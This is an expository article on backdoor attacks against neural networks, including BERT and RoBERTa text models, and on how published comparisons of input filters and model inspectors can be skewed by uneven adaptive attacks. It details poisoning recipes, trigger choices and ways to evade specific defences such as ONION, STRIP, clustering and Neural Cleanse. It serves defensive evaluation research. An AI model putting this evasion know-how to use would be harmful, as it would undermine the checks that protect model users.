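# Adaptive attacks in comparisons of input filters and model inspectors for backdoor defence

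## Backdoors and the two kinds of defence

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A trigger may be a coloured patch in the corner of a photograph, a rare word, a fixed sentence, or something less obvious, such as a grammatical structure or a writing style. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) recounts a well-known example with a street-sign classifier. Researchers put a special sticker on pictures of stop signs, labelled them as speed limits and added them to the training data. The trained model recognised plain stop signs but classified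 stop signs with the sticker as speed limits.

Backdoor defences come in two broad kinds. An input filter examines each input and blocks or rewrites suspicious ones, without judging the model. A model inspector examines the model's weights or activations (the numbers an input produces inside the network), or searches for a hidden trigger. Papers often rank both kinds in a single table. How useful such a table is depends on how hard someone tried to defeat each defence, and judging that requires knowing what each defence relies on.

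### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The most studied route is data poisoning. The attacker controls a small part of the training data and nothing else. They choose a trigger, add it to some samples, change the labels of those samples to a target label, and leave the victim to train on the mixture. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the result as one minimisation over the model's parameters θ:

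θ_P = argmin over θ of [ Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over clean samples + Σ L(f(x*; θ), y_t) over poisoned samples ]

Here L is the training loss, x* is an input with the trigger added, and y_t is the target label. The first sum keeps the model accurate and the second installs the backdoor. The victim's own training code minimises both, with no sign that anything is wrong.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small amount of training data. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, stamped a small square on 600 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, labelled them all "7", and trained a model on the mixture. The model classified 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. It classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for a model with no backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training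 images for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned images to the target label was often enough, though in their weakest run with that number, the model assigned the target label to only 74% of triggered images.

An attacker who controls the training run can add a third term to the minimisation, such as a penalty that grows when triggered inputs produce unusual internal activity. A poisoner can only try to get a similar effect indirectly, through the choice of samples. An attacker can also leave training alone and edit the weights, by tampering with a model file before the victim downloads it or by corrupting it in memory. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe such attacks in which a single flipped bit activates or implants the backdoor, and they point out that weight tampering may leave no trace in the training data. So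 a threat model, which states what the attacker and the defender can each see and change and what resources each has, must come before any claim that a defence works.

The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored model is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, and its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. A successful attack has a high ASR and barely changes clean accuracy, and a good defence lowers ASR without lowering clean accuracy. The baseline for ASR is above zero because a model without a backdoor also misclassifies some inputs as the target label. In one of the CIFAR-10 settings that Tran and colleagues tried, a network trained on clean data put 8.0% of the triggered images in the target class, so a defence that reduced ASR to 8.3% there had nearly reached the baseline.

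### Input filters

ONION is a filter for text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, started from the observation that almost all the text backdoors of the time inserted a word or sentence that had nothing to do with its surroundings. Such an insertion raises perplexity, a language model's measure of how surprising a text is. ONION measures the perplexity p_0 of the whole input with GPT-2, a general-purpose language model. It then deletes each word in turn and measures again, which gives p_i for the text without word i. The suspicion score of word i is the drop:

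f_i = p_0 − p_i

ONION gives a word a large positive score if removing it makes the text much less surprising. It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model.

Take an invented restaurant review, "The soup was hot bq and the staff were kind", in which "bq" is the trigger. Suppose that the whole sentence has a perplexity of 420 and that the threshold is 100. (These numbers are invented too.)

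| Word deleted | Perplexity without it (p_i) | Suspicion score (f_i) |
|---|---|---|
| soup | 470 | −50 |
| hot | 405 | 15 |
| bq | 95 | 325 |
| staff | 455 | −35 |

The filter removes only "bq", so the model receives a normal review. A ten-word sentence requires eleven perplexity measurements. The defender uses clean validation data to find the lowest threshold that doesn't hurt accuracy, and needs neither poisoned samples nor access to the model's internals.

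Qi, Chen and colleagues found that ONION cut ASR by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one, across five attacks, three datasets and several models. In one of their tests, which used a rare-word trigger in movie reviews, ONION removed the trigger word from 690 of 912 poisoned reviews, and ASR on those fell to 18%. It missed the word in the other 222, and every one of those attacks succeeded. Some of the 18% must be ordinary error, because the same model misclassified about 9% of clean reviews.

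If the trigger is a fluent sentence, such as "I went there on a Tuesday," deleting any single word makes the text worse, so no word gets a high score. *RAP* (2021), which proposes a rival filter, gives this as the reason that ONION did well against rare words but failed against an inserted natural sentence. The original ONION paper reported somewhat better results for a fixed-sentence trigger, with ASR against the language model BERT falling by between 24 and 63 points, depending on the dataset. More recent results still vary by attack. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), one attack on a news-classification task kept an ASR of only 26% to 50% after ONION, depending on the target model, while another stayed at 100% on every model.

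STRIP, by Gao and colleagues, is an input filter that uses the suspect model. It blends each incoming image with each of N clean images from a held-out set and runs all N blends through the model. When a clean picture of an 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the prediction changes almost every time. If the 8 carries the square from the MNIST example, the model predicts 7 whatever the image is blended with, because the backdoor responds only to the square. STRIP therefore treats unusually stable predictions as a warning sign.

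Gao and colleagues measure stability with Shannon entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy of the n-th blend is H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, where y_i is the probability of class i, and an input's score is the average of H_n over all N blends. The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a defender willing to flag 1% of clean images would set the threshold at 0.28. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below 10⁻⁸, so STRIP caught them all.

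A filter's false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. *STRIP* claims that fixing the false rejection rate at 1% always kept the false acceptance rate below 1%, but its own results include an exception, the MNIST square, where 1.85% of triggered digits got through. The paper also acknowledges that the method depends on a trigger that works on any image. If the backdoor fires only when the trigger appears on, say, pictures of animals, blending can disturb the trigger's effect and the stable predictions may disappear.

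Text cannot be blended like images, but a defender can replace random words and watch the predictions in the same way. Both versions use only the model's outputs. ONION does not use the suspect model at all.

### Model inspectors

The best-known inspectors rely on latent separability, the tendency of poisoned and clean samples to form separate clusters in a model's internal representations. Chen and colleagues explain the tendency through the reasons for a prediction. A network that gives the label "speed limit" to a real speed-limit sign responds to the features of such signs. Given a stop sign with a sticker, it responds to stop-sign features plus the sticker. The label is the same and the activations differ. Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, turns this into a procedure:

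1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the late-layer representation R(x_i) of every sample and subtract the label's average, R̂.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each sample the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects, and retrain from scratch.

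In one run with 500 poisoned images, seven survived the removal and ASR fell from 89.8% to 1.5%. A defender who expects at most 250 poisoned images removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean (7% of CIFAR-10's training set). Tran and colleagues also prove that the method is guaranteed to work if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned fraction. Halving the poisoned fraction doubles the squared distance that the proof requires. An attacker can therefore avoid this guarantee by poisoning less data and bringing the two averages closer together. Defenders still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

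Activation Clustering, from Chen and colleagues, also trains on the suspect data. It takes the last hidden layer's activations for each label, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is bad. A much smaller group is suspicious, since the activations for clean labels tended to split roughly in half. The defender can also retrain without the group and see how the new model classifies it. Clean samples mostly get their own label back, and poisoned ones get their true class. SCAn and SPECTRE, two later defences in this family, refine the same kind of analysis. Their developers claim to find nearly all poisoned samples with very few false alarms, according to *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability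 for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Poisoned samples with subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, separate less well from clean ones, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), though Tran and colleagues removed backdoors of that kind in their own experiments.

Neural Cleanse instead reconstructs the trigger. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger, a small change, to any input sends it to the target label. So for each label, the defender searches for the smallest single modification that pushes all inputs to that label, then compares the sizes. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor, and the modification is a rough copy of the trigger. Gao and colleagues, describing the method as a competitor, say that its developers separated six infected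 models from their six clean counterparts without error. They also say that the computation it needs grows with the number of labels, that it is less effective against large triggers, and that it struggles when many labels have backdoors, because then no label stands out. Abbasi and colleagues add that trigger reconstruction in general struggles when the trigger changes from input to input, which leaves no single patch to recover.

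Some of the remaining inspectors search the model's weights for outliers, such as a few parameters far larger than their neighbours. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call these parameter-space defences in *SoK*, a review of 183 defence papers. Other inspectors rely on a trained classifier. The defender builds a collection of small models, plants backdoors in some of them, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights or their answers to chosen queries. This approach needs no theory of what a backdoor looks like inside a model, but it depends on the planted backdoors resembling the real one.

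The clustering methods clean a suspect training set, while trigger reconstruction, weight reading and trained classifiers judge a finished model. A company that collects its own data from the web can run Spectral Signatures and retrain. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has no training data to cluster, and Gao and colleagues rule out the clustering defences in that case because an attacker is very unlikely to hand over the poisoned samples. The line between filters and inspectors also varies between papers. Cheng and colleagues class training-set cleaning as sample inspection, together with ONION. Grouping the clustering methods with the inspectors makes more sense for comparing attacks, because the attacker has to defeat an analysis of the model's activations.

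### Three grades of attack

Attacks differ in how much attention they pay to the defence, and three grades are worth separating.

An off-the-shelf attack is an existing attack run unchanged, regardless of the defence under test. All five attacks in the ONION experiments were off-the-shelf, and Qi, Chen and colleagues ran them with their default settings.

An assumption-breaking attack tries to violate an assumption shared by a family of defences, without being tuned against any one of them. Qi, Xie and colleagues built two such attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, against latent separability. They put the trigger on some training images but gave some of those images their correct labels. The model can then no longer rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image, which brings the poisoned samples closer to the clean ones. Both attacks require only poisoned data,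 not control of training.

In a defence-tuned attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to a particular defence. Gao and colleagues tried this on STRIP. Besides the usual poisoned images, they added blends of triggered and clean images with random labels, so that the model learned to give scattered predictions during STRIP's test. ASR fell only from 100% to 99.95%, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs became similar. The researchers argued that a defender would still notice the attack, because the entropy of clean inputs had risen above 3.0, close to the maximum of about 3.3 for ten classes, and no longer followed a normal distribution. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that avoids this shift by retraining the model with two penalty terms, which keep the entropies of both groups near their original values. This lowered ASR from 99.97% to 95.16%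 and clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36%. The attack also requires control over the weights, which a data poisoner lacks.

Researchers use "adaptive attack" for both of the last two grades, and some use it more broadly. Gao and colleagues apply it, "to some extent", to five variants that they took from the evaluation of Neural Cleanse, such as larger or more transparent triggers.

This makes it hard to rank defences. *STRIP* compares four in one table: Activation Clustering, with a score near 100%; Neural Cleanse, at 100%; the filter SentiNet, which misses 5.74% of triggered inputs; and STRIP itself, which misses 0.46%. The figures come from different papers that used different datasets and attacks, and STRIP is the only one of the four that Gao and colleagues attacked with anything tuned to it. That imbalance worked against the paper's own method, but it can as easily work the other way.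 If a paper tests its new inspector with rare-word triggers and its rival filter with fluent sentences, or a clustering defence with Adap-Blend and a filter with a plain coloured patch, the ranking may reflect which defence faced the stronger attack, and a reader who sees only the final ASR figures cannot tell.

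## Judging whether a published comparison is fair

Details missing from the final ASR figures are usually in the experiments section or an appendix, where researchers describe their attacks. A reader can sort these details into a small table.

### A five-step audit

1. List every defence in the comparison, including the one the paper proposes.
2. List the attacks that each defence faced. Tuned attacks often appear in a short section near the end, so the headline table is not enough.
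3. Mark each pairing of attack and defence as off-the-shelf, assumption-breaking or defence-tuned. The grade belongs to the pairing. Adap-Blend goes after the clusters that Activation Clustering looks for, but against STRIP, which doesn't use clusters, it is an existing attack run unchanged.
4. Note who designed each attack and with what budget: whether they controlled a little data or the whole training run, how many samples they poisoned, and how many variants they tried.
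5. Look for empty cells, where a defence escaped a grade of attack that a rival had to face.

It helps to record the ASR without any defence too, since a low final ASR may only reflect a weak attack. Abad and colleagues ran Blended, an attack that lays a faint image over the whole picture, on CIFAR-100 with no defence. Its ASR was 37% to 51% on three convolutional networks and 99% on a vision transformer. If Blended had an ASR of 45% against a defence on one of those convolutional networks, the defence might have had no effect.

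*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a good example to practise on. It defends text classifiers by judging one input at a time, as a filter does, but it reads the model's activations, as an inspector does. The defender uses clean data to set each neuron's normal range at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. If an input pushes too many neurons out of range, BadActs treats it as suspicious and pulls its activations back into intervals fitted on clean data.

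Yi and colleagues compared this with two filters that delete words: ONION, and AttDef, which removes words that contribute too much to the prediction. They also compared the detection step with three other detectors. One was STRIP. Another was RAP, which adds a word to the front of an input and flags the input if the prediction barely moves. The last was DAN, which measures how far an input's activations lie from clean ones. Every defence faced the same four existing attacks on the same four datasets. On average, ASR was 75% after ONION, 71% after AttDef and 24% after BadActs. The audit of that comparison looks like this:

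| Defence | Rare words, fixed sentence | Bible style, sentence structure | Attack aimed at this defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | off-the-shelf | assumption-breaking | none |
| AttDef | off-the-shelf | assumption-breaking | none |
| STRIP | off-the-shelf | arguable | none |
| RAP | off-the-shelf | arguable | none |
| DAN | off-the-shelf | off-the-shelf | none |
| BadActs | off-the-shelf | off-the-shelf | one, by its own developers, on one dataset |

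The style and sentence-structure triggers leave no odd word to delete, so they break the assumption behind ONION and AttDef. The fixed-sentence trigger is older than ONION, so it counts as off-the-shelf, but ONION has the same problem with it. Averaged over the datasets, BadActs beats ONION by 16 points on rare words and by 56 to 72 points on the other three triggers, so most of its lead comes from triggers that ONION could not have handled. The grade is harder to settle for STRIP and RAP, because changing words may or may not disturb a trigger that lies in the whole sentence.

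The last column is mostly empty. To their credit, Yi and colleagues did attack their own defence, BadActs. They added a training penalty, borrowed from work on images, that pulls the activations of poisoned samples towards clean ones. With BadActs in place, the model's accuracy on triggered inputs fell by between 1 and 14 points, depending on the trigger, and they concluded that the defence is "resistant". For the sentence-structure trigger, accuracy fell from 57% to 44%, which is worse than guessing on a task with two labels. They also found that some neurons stayed far from their clean values even though the overall distance had shrunk. An attacker who knew about BadActs would penalise those neurons, so "defence-tuned" is a generous grade for this attack.

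In their threat model, the attacker hands over a finished model. Such an attacker could also have trained it to evade ONION, STRIP or DAN, but the comparison included no such attack. Yi and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, STRIP scored only 53% against rare words, which is odd because they are the simplest trigger. The method may transfer badly to text, or the baseline may have run with poor settings. If the settings were poor, the comparison was uneven in the effort spent on defences as well as on attacks. Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers who tune one defence put the same effort into tuning the others.

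An attack paper can supply results for both kinds of defence. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tested AFRAIDOOR, a backdoor for models of program code, against both spectral signatures and ONION. Letting ONION delete the one to five most suspicious words from each input stopped nearly every attack with a fixed trigger but had little effect on AFRAIDOOR. Such results are worth looking for, because filling the gaps in a comparison can reverse its ranking.

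### How many papers test an adaptive attacker

Abad and colleagues read 183 defence papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% of the proposed defences consider an adaptive attacker (roughly 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security ones). Only 9 of the 183 papers report results on how stealthy their attacks were, for example whether poisoned samples stand out in the pixels or in the activations. Without those results, readers can't easily tell whether an attack seriously tested a particular kind of defence.

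The same survey's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know how the defence works, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure. The percentage is more trustworthy because it comes from a paper-by-paper count, released as a dataset. The introduction may use a stricter standard, but the survey doesn't explain the difference.

The survey records whether a paper tested an adaptive attacker, but not whether the rival defences faced one too, so a comparison like the one in *BadActs* would count as a yes. The share of papers in which every defence in the table faced an attacker adapted to it is therefore at most 58%, and probably much lower.

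Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, and describe part of this work as re-evaluating defences against "adaptive, stealthy attacks". They used five attacks: BadNets (a visible patch), Blended, WaNet (a slight warping of the image), AdvDoor (a perturbation computed to mislead the model) and Narcissus (which leaves the labels of the poisoned samples correct). All five were already published, and the survey describes no step in which anyone adjusted one to a defence under test. At best, some of them happened to break an assumption behind a defence. The survey names Adap-Blend as an attack that is stealthy in the activations, but the experiments did not include it, even though they tested Spectral Signatures.

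The experiments are still useful because they show that defences which work on small images often fail on large ones. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs, only one defence both kept the model accurate and stopped the backdoor. The experiments do not measure how well any defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

### How the imbalance arises

Much of this happens without bad faith. Researchers designing an attack naturally target one family of defences with a shared weakness. Qi, Xie and colleagues tested Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch on four clustering defences and set aside trigger reconstruction, STRIP and several other kinds of defence, saying "they are not our focus in this work". They also encouraged designers of later defences to test against their attacks.

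Both decisions are reasonable. Problems arise when later researchers take up the invitation and the attack becomes part of a standard list. A new filter that does not look for clusters may then do well against Adap-Blend while Spectral Signatures does badly. The table makes the filter look stronger in general, although the result shows only that it has a different weakness. A filter paper that reuses a sentence-structure trigger can create the same imbalance in the opposite direction.

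*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) runs STRIP and RAP from a public toolkit against Hidden Killer, an existing attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger. Neither filter ever caught more than half of the triggered inputs. The two older filters are therefore weak against that trigger, but the test doesn't show how the paper's new defence, which targets this kind of trigger, would do against an attacker who had read about it.

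Standard benchmarks can entrench unfair comparisons. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, blame differing experimental settings for unfair comparisons between defences, and they built a shared codebase with 16 attacks and 27 defences to fix that. A later 2024 edition of *BackdoorBench* covers 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 pairings. Testing every defence on the same data and models removes one source of unfairness, but using the same list of attacks does not ensure that every defence is attacked equally hard. If five of the twenty attacks break one family's assumption and none breaks another's, the benchmark favours the second family however carefully it is run.

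A paper centred on adaptive attacks needs auditing too. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), an attacker can weaken SCAn by suppressing the separation between clean and poisoned representations, and STRIP by manipulating the entropy of triggered inputs. An attacker can also weaken TeCo, a filter that checks how steady predictions stay as an image is increasingly corrupted, by training the model to behave consistently at every corruption level. These attacks are all adapted to rival defences, so a reader should also check the results for attacks tuned to TED-LaST itself.

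### Why uneven scores cannot be ranked

The case against uneven comparisons has four premises:

1. A defence is as robust as its result against the worst attack that the threat model allows.
2. Its result against any single allowed attack is at least as good as its result against the worst one. A score against an unadapted attacker is therefore an upper bound on robustness.
3. The distance between that bound and the truth depends on how hard someone worked to beat that particular defence.
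4. Two upper bounds at unknown and different distances from the truth do not reveal which true value is higher.

In symbols, let A be the set of allowed attacks and ASR(d, a) the success rate that attack a keeps against defence d. The robustness of d is

R(d) = 1 − max over a in A of ASR(d, a)

A test that uses only some of the attacks in A gives a score U(d), which is 1 minus the highest ASR among the attacks tried. U(d) can never be lower than R(d). Call the difference the slack, s(d) = U(d) − R(d). For two defences,

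R(d₁) − R(d₂) = [U(d₁) − U(d₂)] − [s(d₁) − s(d₂)]

The left side is the real lead, and the first bracket is the lead in the table. The two are equal only if d₁ and d₂ have the same slack. If d₁'s slack exceeds d₂'s by more than the lead in the table, the real order is the reverse of the published one.

*BadActs* reports a worst-case ASR on Yelp reviews of 98.7% for ONION and 31.3% for BadActs. Their scores are therefore 1.3% and 68.7%, a lead of about 67 points for BadActs. ONION's true robustness lies between 0% and 1.3%, so its slack is tiny and there is no need to test it against stronger attacks. The true robustness of BadActs could lie anywhere between 0% and 68.7%.

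This is an exception to the rule that uneven bounds cannot be ranked. A defence whose score is already near zero cannot fall much further, so no rival can turn out much worse. The comparison therefore shows that ONION fails against sentence-structure triggers and that BadActs is no worse than ONION, give or take a point. It doesn't show that BadActs is good, though most readers would conclude that from its 67-point lead. A gap between two middling scores is far less informative.

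Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, measured some of the realistic slack without inventing a new attack. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a language model, on two datasets with three kinds of trigger, and varied only how intensely the model learned from the poisoned data. The default setting poisoned 3% of the data and stopped training once ASR reached 70%. An aggressive setting used a learning rate five times higher and trained for 200 passes over the data. A conservative setting poisoned 0.5%, halved the learning rate and stopped early.

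These backdoors were tested on three inspectors, PICCOLO and DBS, which reconstruct triggers, and a classifier trained on summary statistics of model weights. Aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings. On a hate-speech dataset, the trained classifier's detection rate could fall from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training worked better against DBS and the trained classifier, while conservative training worked better against PICCOLO.

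Yan and colleagues trace this to two mechanisms. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so a gradient-based search has no useful gradient to follow. Conservative training preserves the gradient, but the true trigger's effect is too weak for the inspector to recognise it as a backdoor. In their example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 under default training. An evaluation that used only one of the two settings would have made some inspectors look better than they are and others worse. Both settings require an attacker who controls training, so these results are weak evidence about attackers who can only add samples to a dataset.

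The second premise holds only if the test attack belongs to the threat model. A score against an attacker who rewrites the weights is not an upper bound on robustness against a data poisoner, who may be much less capable. The bound also applies only to the defence as configured in the test. If STRIP did run with poor settings in the *BadActs* comparison, its robustness under good settings could be higher than its score. Neither point makes a ranking based on uneven tests reliable, and poor configuration is another way for a ranking to go wrong.

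### Four objections

Some people who favour model inspectors will object that this argument ignores how weak a data poisoner is. They will say that someone who can only add a few samples to a training set has no direct control over activations or weights and cannot evade every inspector, so the published scores for inspectors are probably close to the truth. This objection is partly right. Qi, Xie and colleagues used only poisoned data and got past all four clustering defences they tested. But they could still see a difference between poisoned and clean samples when they gave a separating algorithm the true labels, and their attacks became easier to detect at around 1,000 poisoned samples. They leave open whether a poisoner could ever make the two groups indistinguishable.

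So an inspector might hold up well against this attacker, but four successes against leading defences are a poor basis for assuming so. Attacks on filters face the same limit, but a poisoner can choose a fluent sentence as the trigger without controlling training. If filters are easier for this attacker to beat, testing both defences against an adapted poisoner will show it. Many inspectors are also meant to check models trained by strangers, where the attacker can do more than poison data. Yan and colleagues cite proofs that, under specific assumptions, nobody can detect a backdoor at all.

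Secrecy is a weak reason to treat the score against an untuned attack as the realistic one. A company can hide which filter it runs and replace it later, while the attacker must choose a trigger before training, but this only blocks attacks tuned to the defence. An attacker who picks a sentence-structure trigger defeats ONION without knowing its threshold, or even that anybody is using it. It is also unclear why secrecy should favour filters over inspectors. A filter runs on every query, so an attacker can send inputs and learn from what it blocks, while an inspector can run once, in private, before deployment.

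The stronger half of this objection is that defenders can update their filters. A backdoor is hard to change after the victim has the model, so a defender who can switch filters gets to move second. But a defender can also run a newer inspector on the same model, so the advantage isn't specific to filters. If this advantage matters, researchers can measure it by fixing the attack first and choosing the defence afterwards, rather than assuming it and giving one side an easier attacker.

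The hardest objection to dismiss is that an uneven test can also be the accurate one. Suppose a website that hosts models scans every upload with a published inspector, and a bank downloads one of the models and adds its own filter. The attacker can practise against the inspector for weeks but doesn't know about the bank's filter. Testing the inspector with a tuned attack and the filter with an assumption-breaking one would describe that situation well. In other deployments, the defender can't choose between the two. Abad and colleagues point out that customers of closed models, such as those OpenAI provides, can only use the model as it is, so they can't use an inspector.

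This justifies an uneven test when the threat model requires one and the conclusion stays within that threat model. In most published tables, though, the unevenness depends on who wrote the paper, and this doesn't justify it. The threat model of *BadActs* gives no reason why an attacker who supplies the model would adapt to BadActs but not to ONION.

Finally, popular defences attract more attacks. Abad and colleagues found that STRIP and Fine-Pruning (which removes neurons from a suspect model and retrains it) are the second and third most common baselines, so other researchers have had years to find their faults. The developers of a new defence aren't to blame for that, but the old defence's results give a tighter upper bound on its robustness, so the new one will tend to look better than it is. Still, how often a defence appears as a baseline is a poor guide to how hard it has been tested,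 because most of those comparisons rerun the same few attacks. By the survey's count, the five attacks that defence papers use most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

### Inspectors that fail without an adaptive attacker

Inspectors can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested three well-known inspectors, each within its developers' stated threat model. They tested Neural Cleanse and ABS with a small fixed patch covering about 3.5% of the image, which both should catch. They found two failures for each of the three inspectors.

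The neatest one is a piece of arithmetic. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a label whose reconstructed trigger is unusually small, scores each model with an anomaly index:

AI = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An index above 2 marks the model as backdoored. Now take a model with only two labels, whose reconstructed triggers have sizes 10 and 90. The median is 50, and both sizes lie 40 away from it, so MAD is 40 and the index is 40 / (1.4826 × 40) = 0.67. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same answer, because the two distances are always equal and cancel out. Neural Cleanse in this form can never flag a two-label model, whatever it contains.

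Neural Cleanse also did poorly on deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues tried it on four large architectures with two datasets each, and it distinguished clean from backdoored models in only one of the eight combinations. In two others it flagged both the clean and the backdoored model.

ABS stimulates neurons one at a time to find a few that control the backdoor. It missed backdoors with an ASR above 99% when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the training data, which is already more than most attackers need. Qiu and colleagues think that lower poisoning rates spread the backdoor over many neurons. Their other ABS failure is less clear evidence because they deliberately spread the backdoor out by keeping every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean model. This is closer to an assumption-breaking attack than to an ordinary one.

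MNTD, which relies on a trained classifier, did worst. When Qiu and colleagues set its decision threshold using the thousands of small models it learns from, as a real user would have to, its accuracy on new models was between 50% and 53%. Its ability to rank models also depended on how long the clean test models had been trained. On CIFAR-10, training them for eight passes over the data instead of four cut its AUROC from 96% to 50%. MNTD seems to have learned to recognise well-trained models, since the backdoored models in its examples had always learned the backdoor task thoroughly. Yan and colleagues later found a similar sensitivity in their own trained classifier, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one implementation.

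Qiu and colleagues still rate Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three, because it works in common cases. Their results matter for the audit because the problems they found can affect comparisons whose cells look complete. A paper may report that its new filter beats Neural Cleanse on a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, using the same off-the-shelf attack against both defences, and every grade in the audit table will match. But if the comparison used Neural Cleanse's standard index on this two-label task, Neural Cleanse could not have won. A careful reader therefore also notes the number of labels, the network architecture and the poisoning rate for each row, and checks them against the conditions in which each defence is known to work.

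## Syntactic and style triggers against input filters

ONION works best on triggers that are stray words. An attacker can get around it by using sentence structure or writing style as the trigger. Researchers often include both of these kinds of trigger when they compare filters with inspectors. Attack success rates for these triggers need careful interpretation, because rewriting a sentence can mislead even a model that has no backdoor.

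### Why deleting words does not help

An attacker could instead use an opening subordinate clause as the trigger. Without the "bq", the invented restaurant review reads "The soup was hot and the staff were kind." The attacker rewrites it as "When the soup came it was hot, and the staff were kind." The trigger is now the order of the clauses, which depends on several words and a comma. Removing "when" makes the text clumsier, so its perplexity rises and "when" gets a negative score. The other words get similar scores. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because ONION would then delete ordinary words from clean reviews too.

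A writing style is spread even more thinly across a text. A passage in the style of the Bible differs from a modern film review in vocabulary, word order and rhythm, so deleting one word leaves the rest of the style in place.

Rewritten text can even have lower perplexity than the original. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used GPT-2 to measure the average perplexity of film-review sentences. It was 224 for untouched sentences, 302 for those with an inserted rare word, 249 for those with an inserted fixed sentence, and 187 for those rewritten into the trigger structure. A filter that flagged whole texts for high perplexity would therefore do no better than ONION. The rewritten sentences probably scored low partly because the researchers discarded rewrites with very high perplexity.

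People also struggled to spot sentences with a rewritten structure. Annotators saw 40 poisoned sentences mixed with 160 normal ones and had to pick out those that a machine had altered. Their F1 score on the poisoned sentences, which combines how many they found with how often their picks were correct, was 87 for the inserted sentence, 73 for the inserted words and 10 for the rewritten structure.

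### Sentence structure: Hidden Killer

Qi, Li and colleagues attacked classifiers for film-review sentiment (SST-2), offensive language (OLID) and news topics (AG's News). The victim models were BERT and a BiLSTM, an older recurrent network. They tested BERT both immediately after the poisoned training and after further fine-tuning on clean data.

The attack needs a high poisoning rate. Qi, Li and colleagues tuned the rate to maximise ASR while clean accuracy fell by less than 2%, and settled on 20% of the training set, or 30% when clean fine-tuning followed. On SST-2, 20% is about 1,400 sentences, and on AG's News it is more than 21,000 articles. The CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier often worked with 0.5%. The researchers suspect that a model needs more examples to learn something as abstract as sentence structure.

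This is how ASR changed when they put ONION in front of BERT, with no further fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 40% | 100% → 81% | 98.2% → 98.0% |
| OLID | 100% → 53% | 100% → 59% | 99.2% → 98.9% |
| AG's News | 100% → 52% | 100% → 37% | 99.9% → 97.7% |

Across all nine combinations of dataset and model setting, ONION lowered the structure trigger's ASR by about 1.2 points on average, and the ASR never fell below 91%. The researchers say that the ASR of the insertion attacks dropped to about 50%. That fits the rare-word trigger, which averaged 49%, better than the fixed-sentence trigger, which averaged 66% and stayed above 80% in every SST-2 test.

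### Writing style: StyleBkd

The same research group published a second attack, StyleBkd, a few months later. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested it against BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, using SST-2, AG's News and a hate-speech dataset. They again tuned the poisoning rate, this time allowing clean accuracy to fall by up to 3%.

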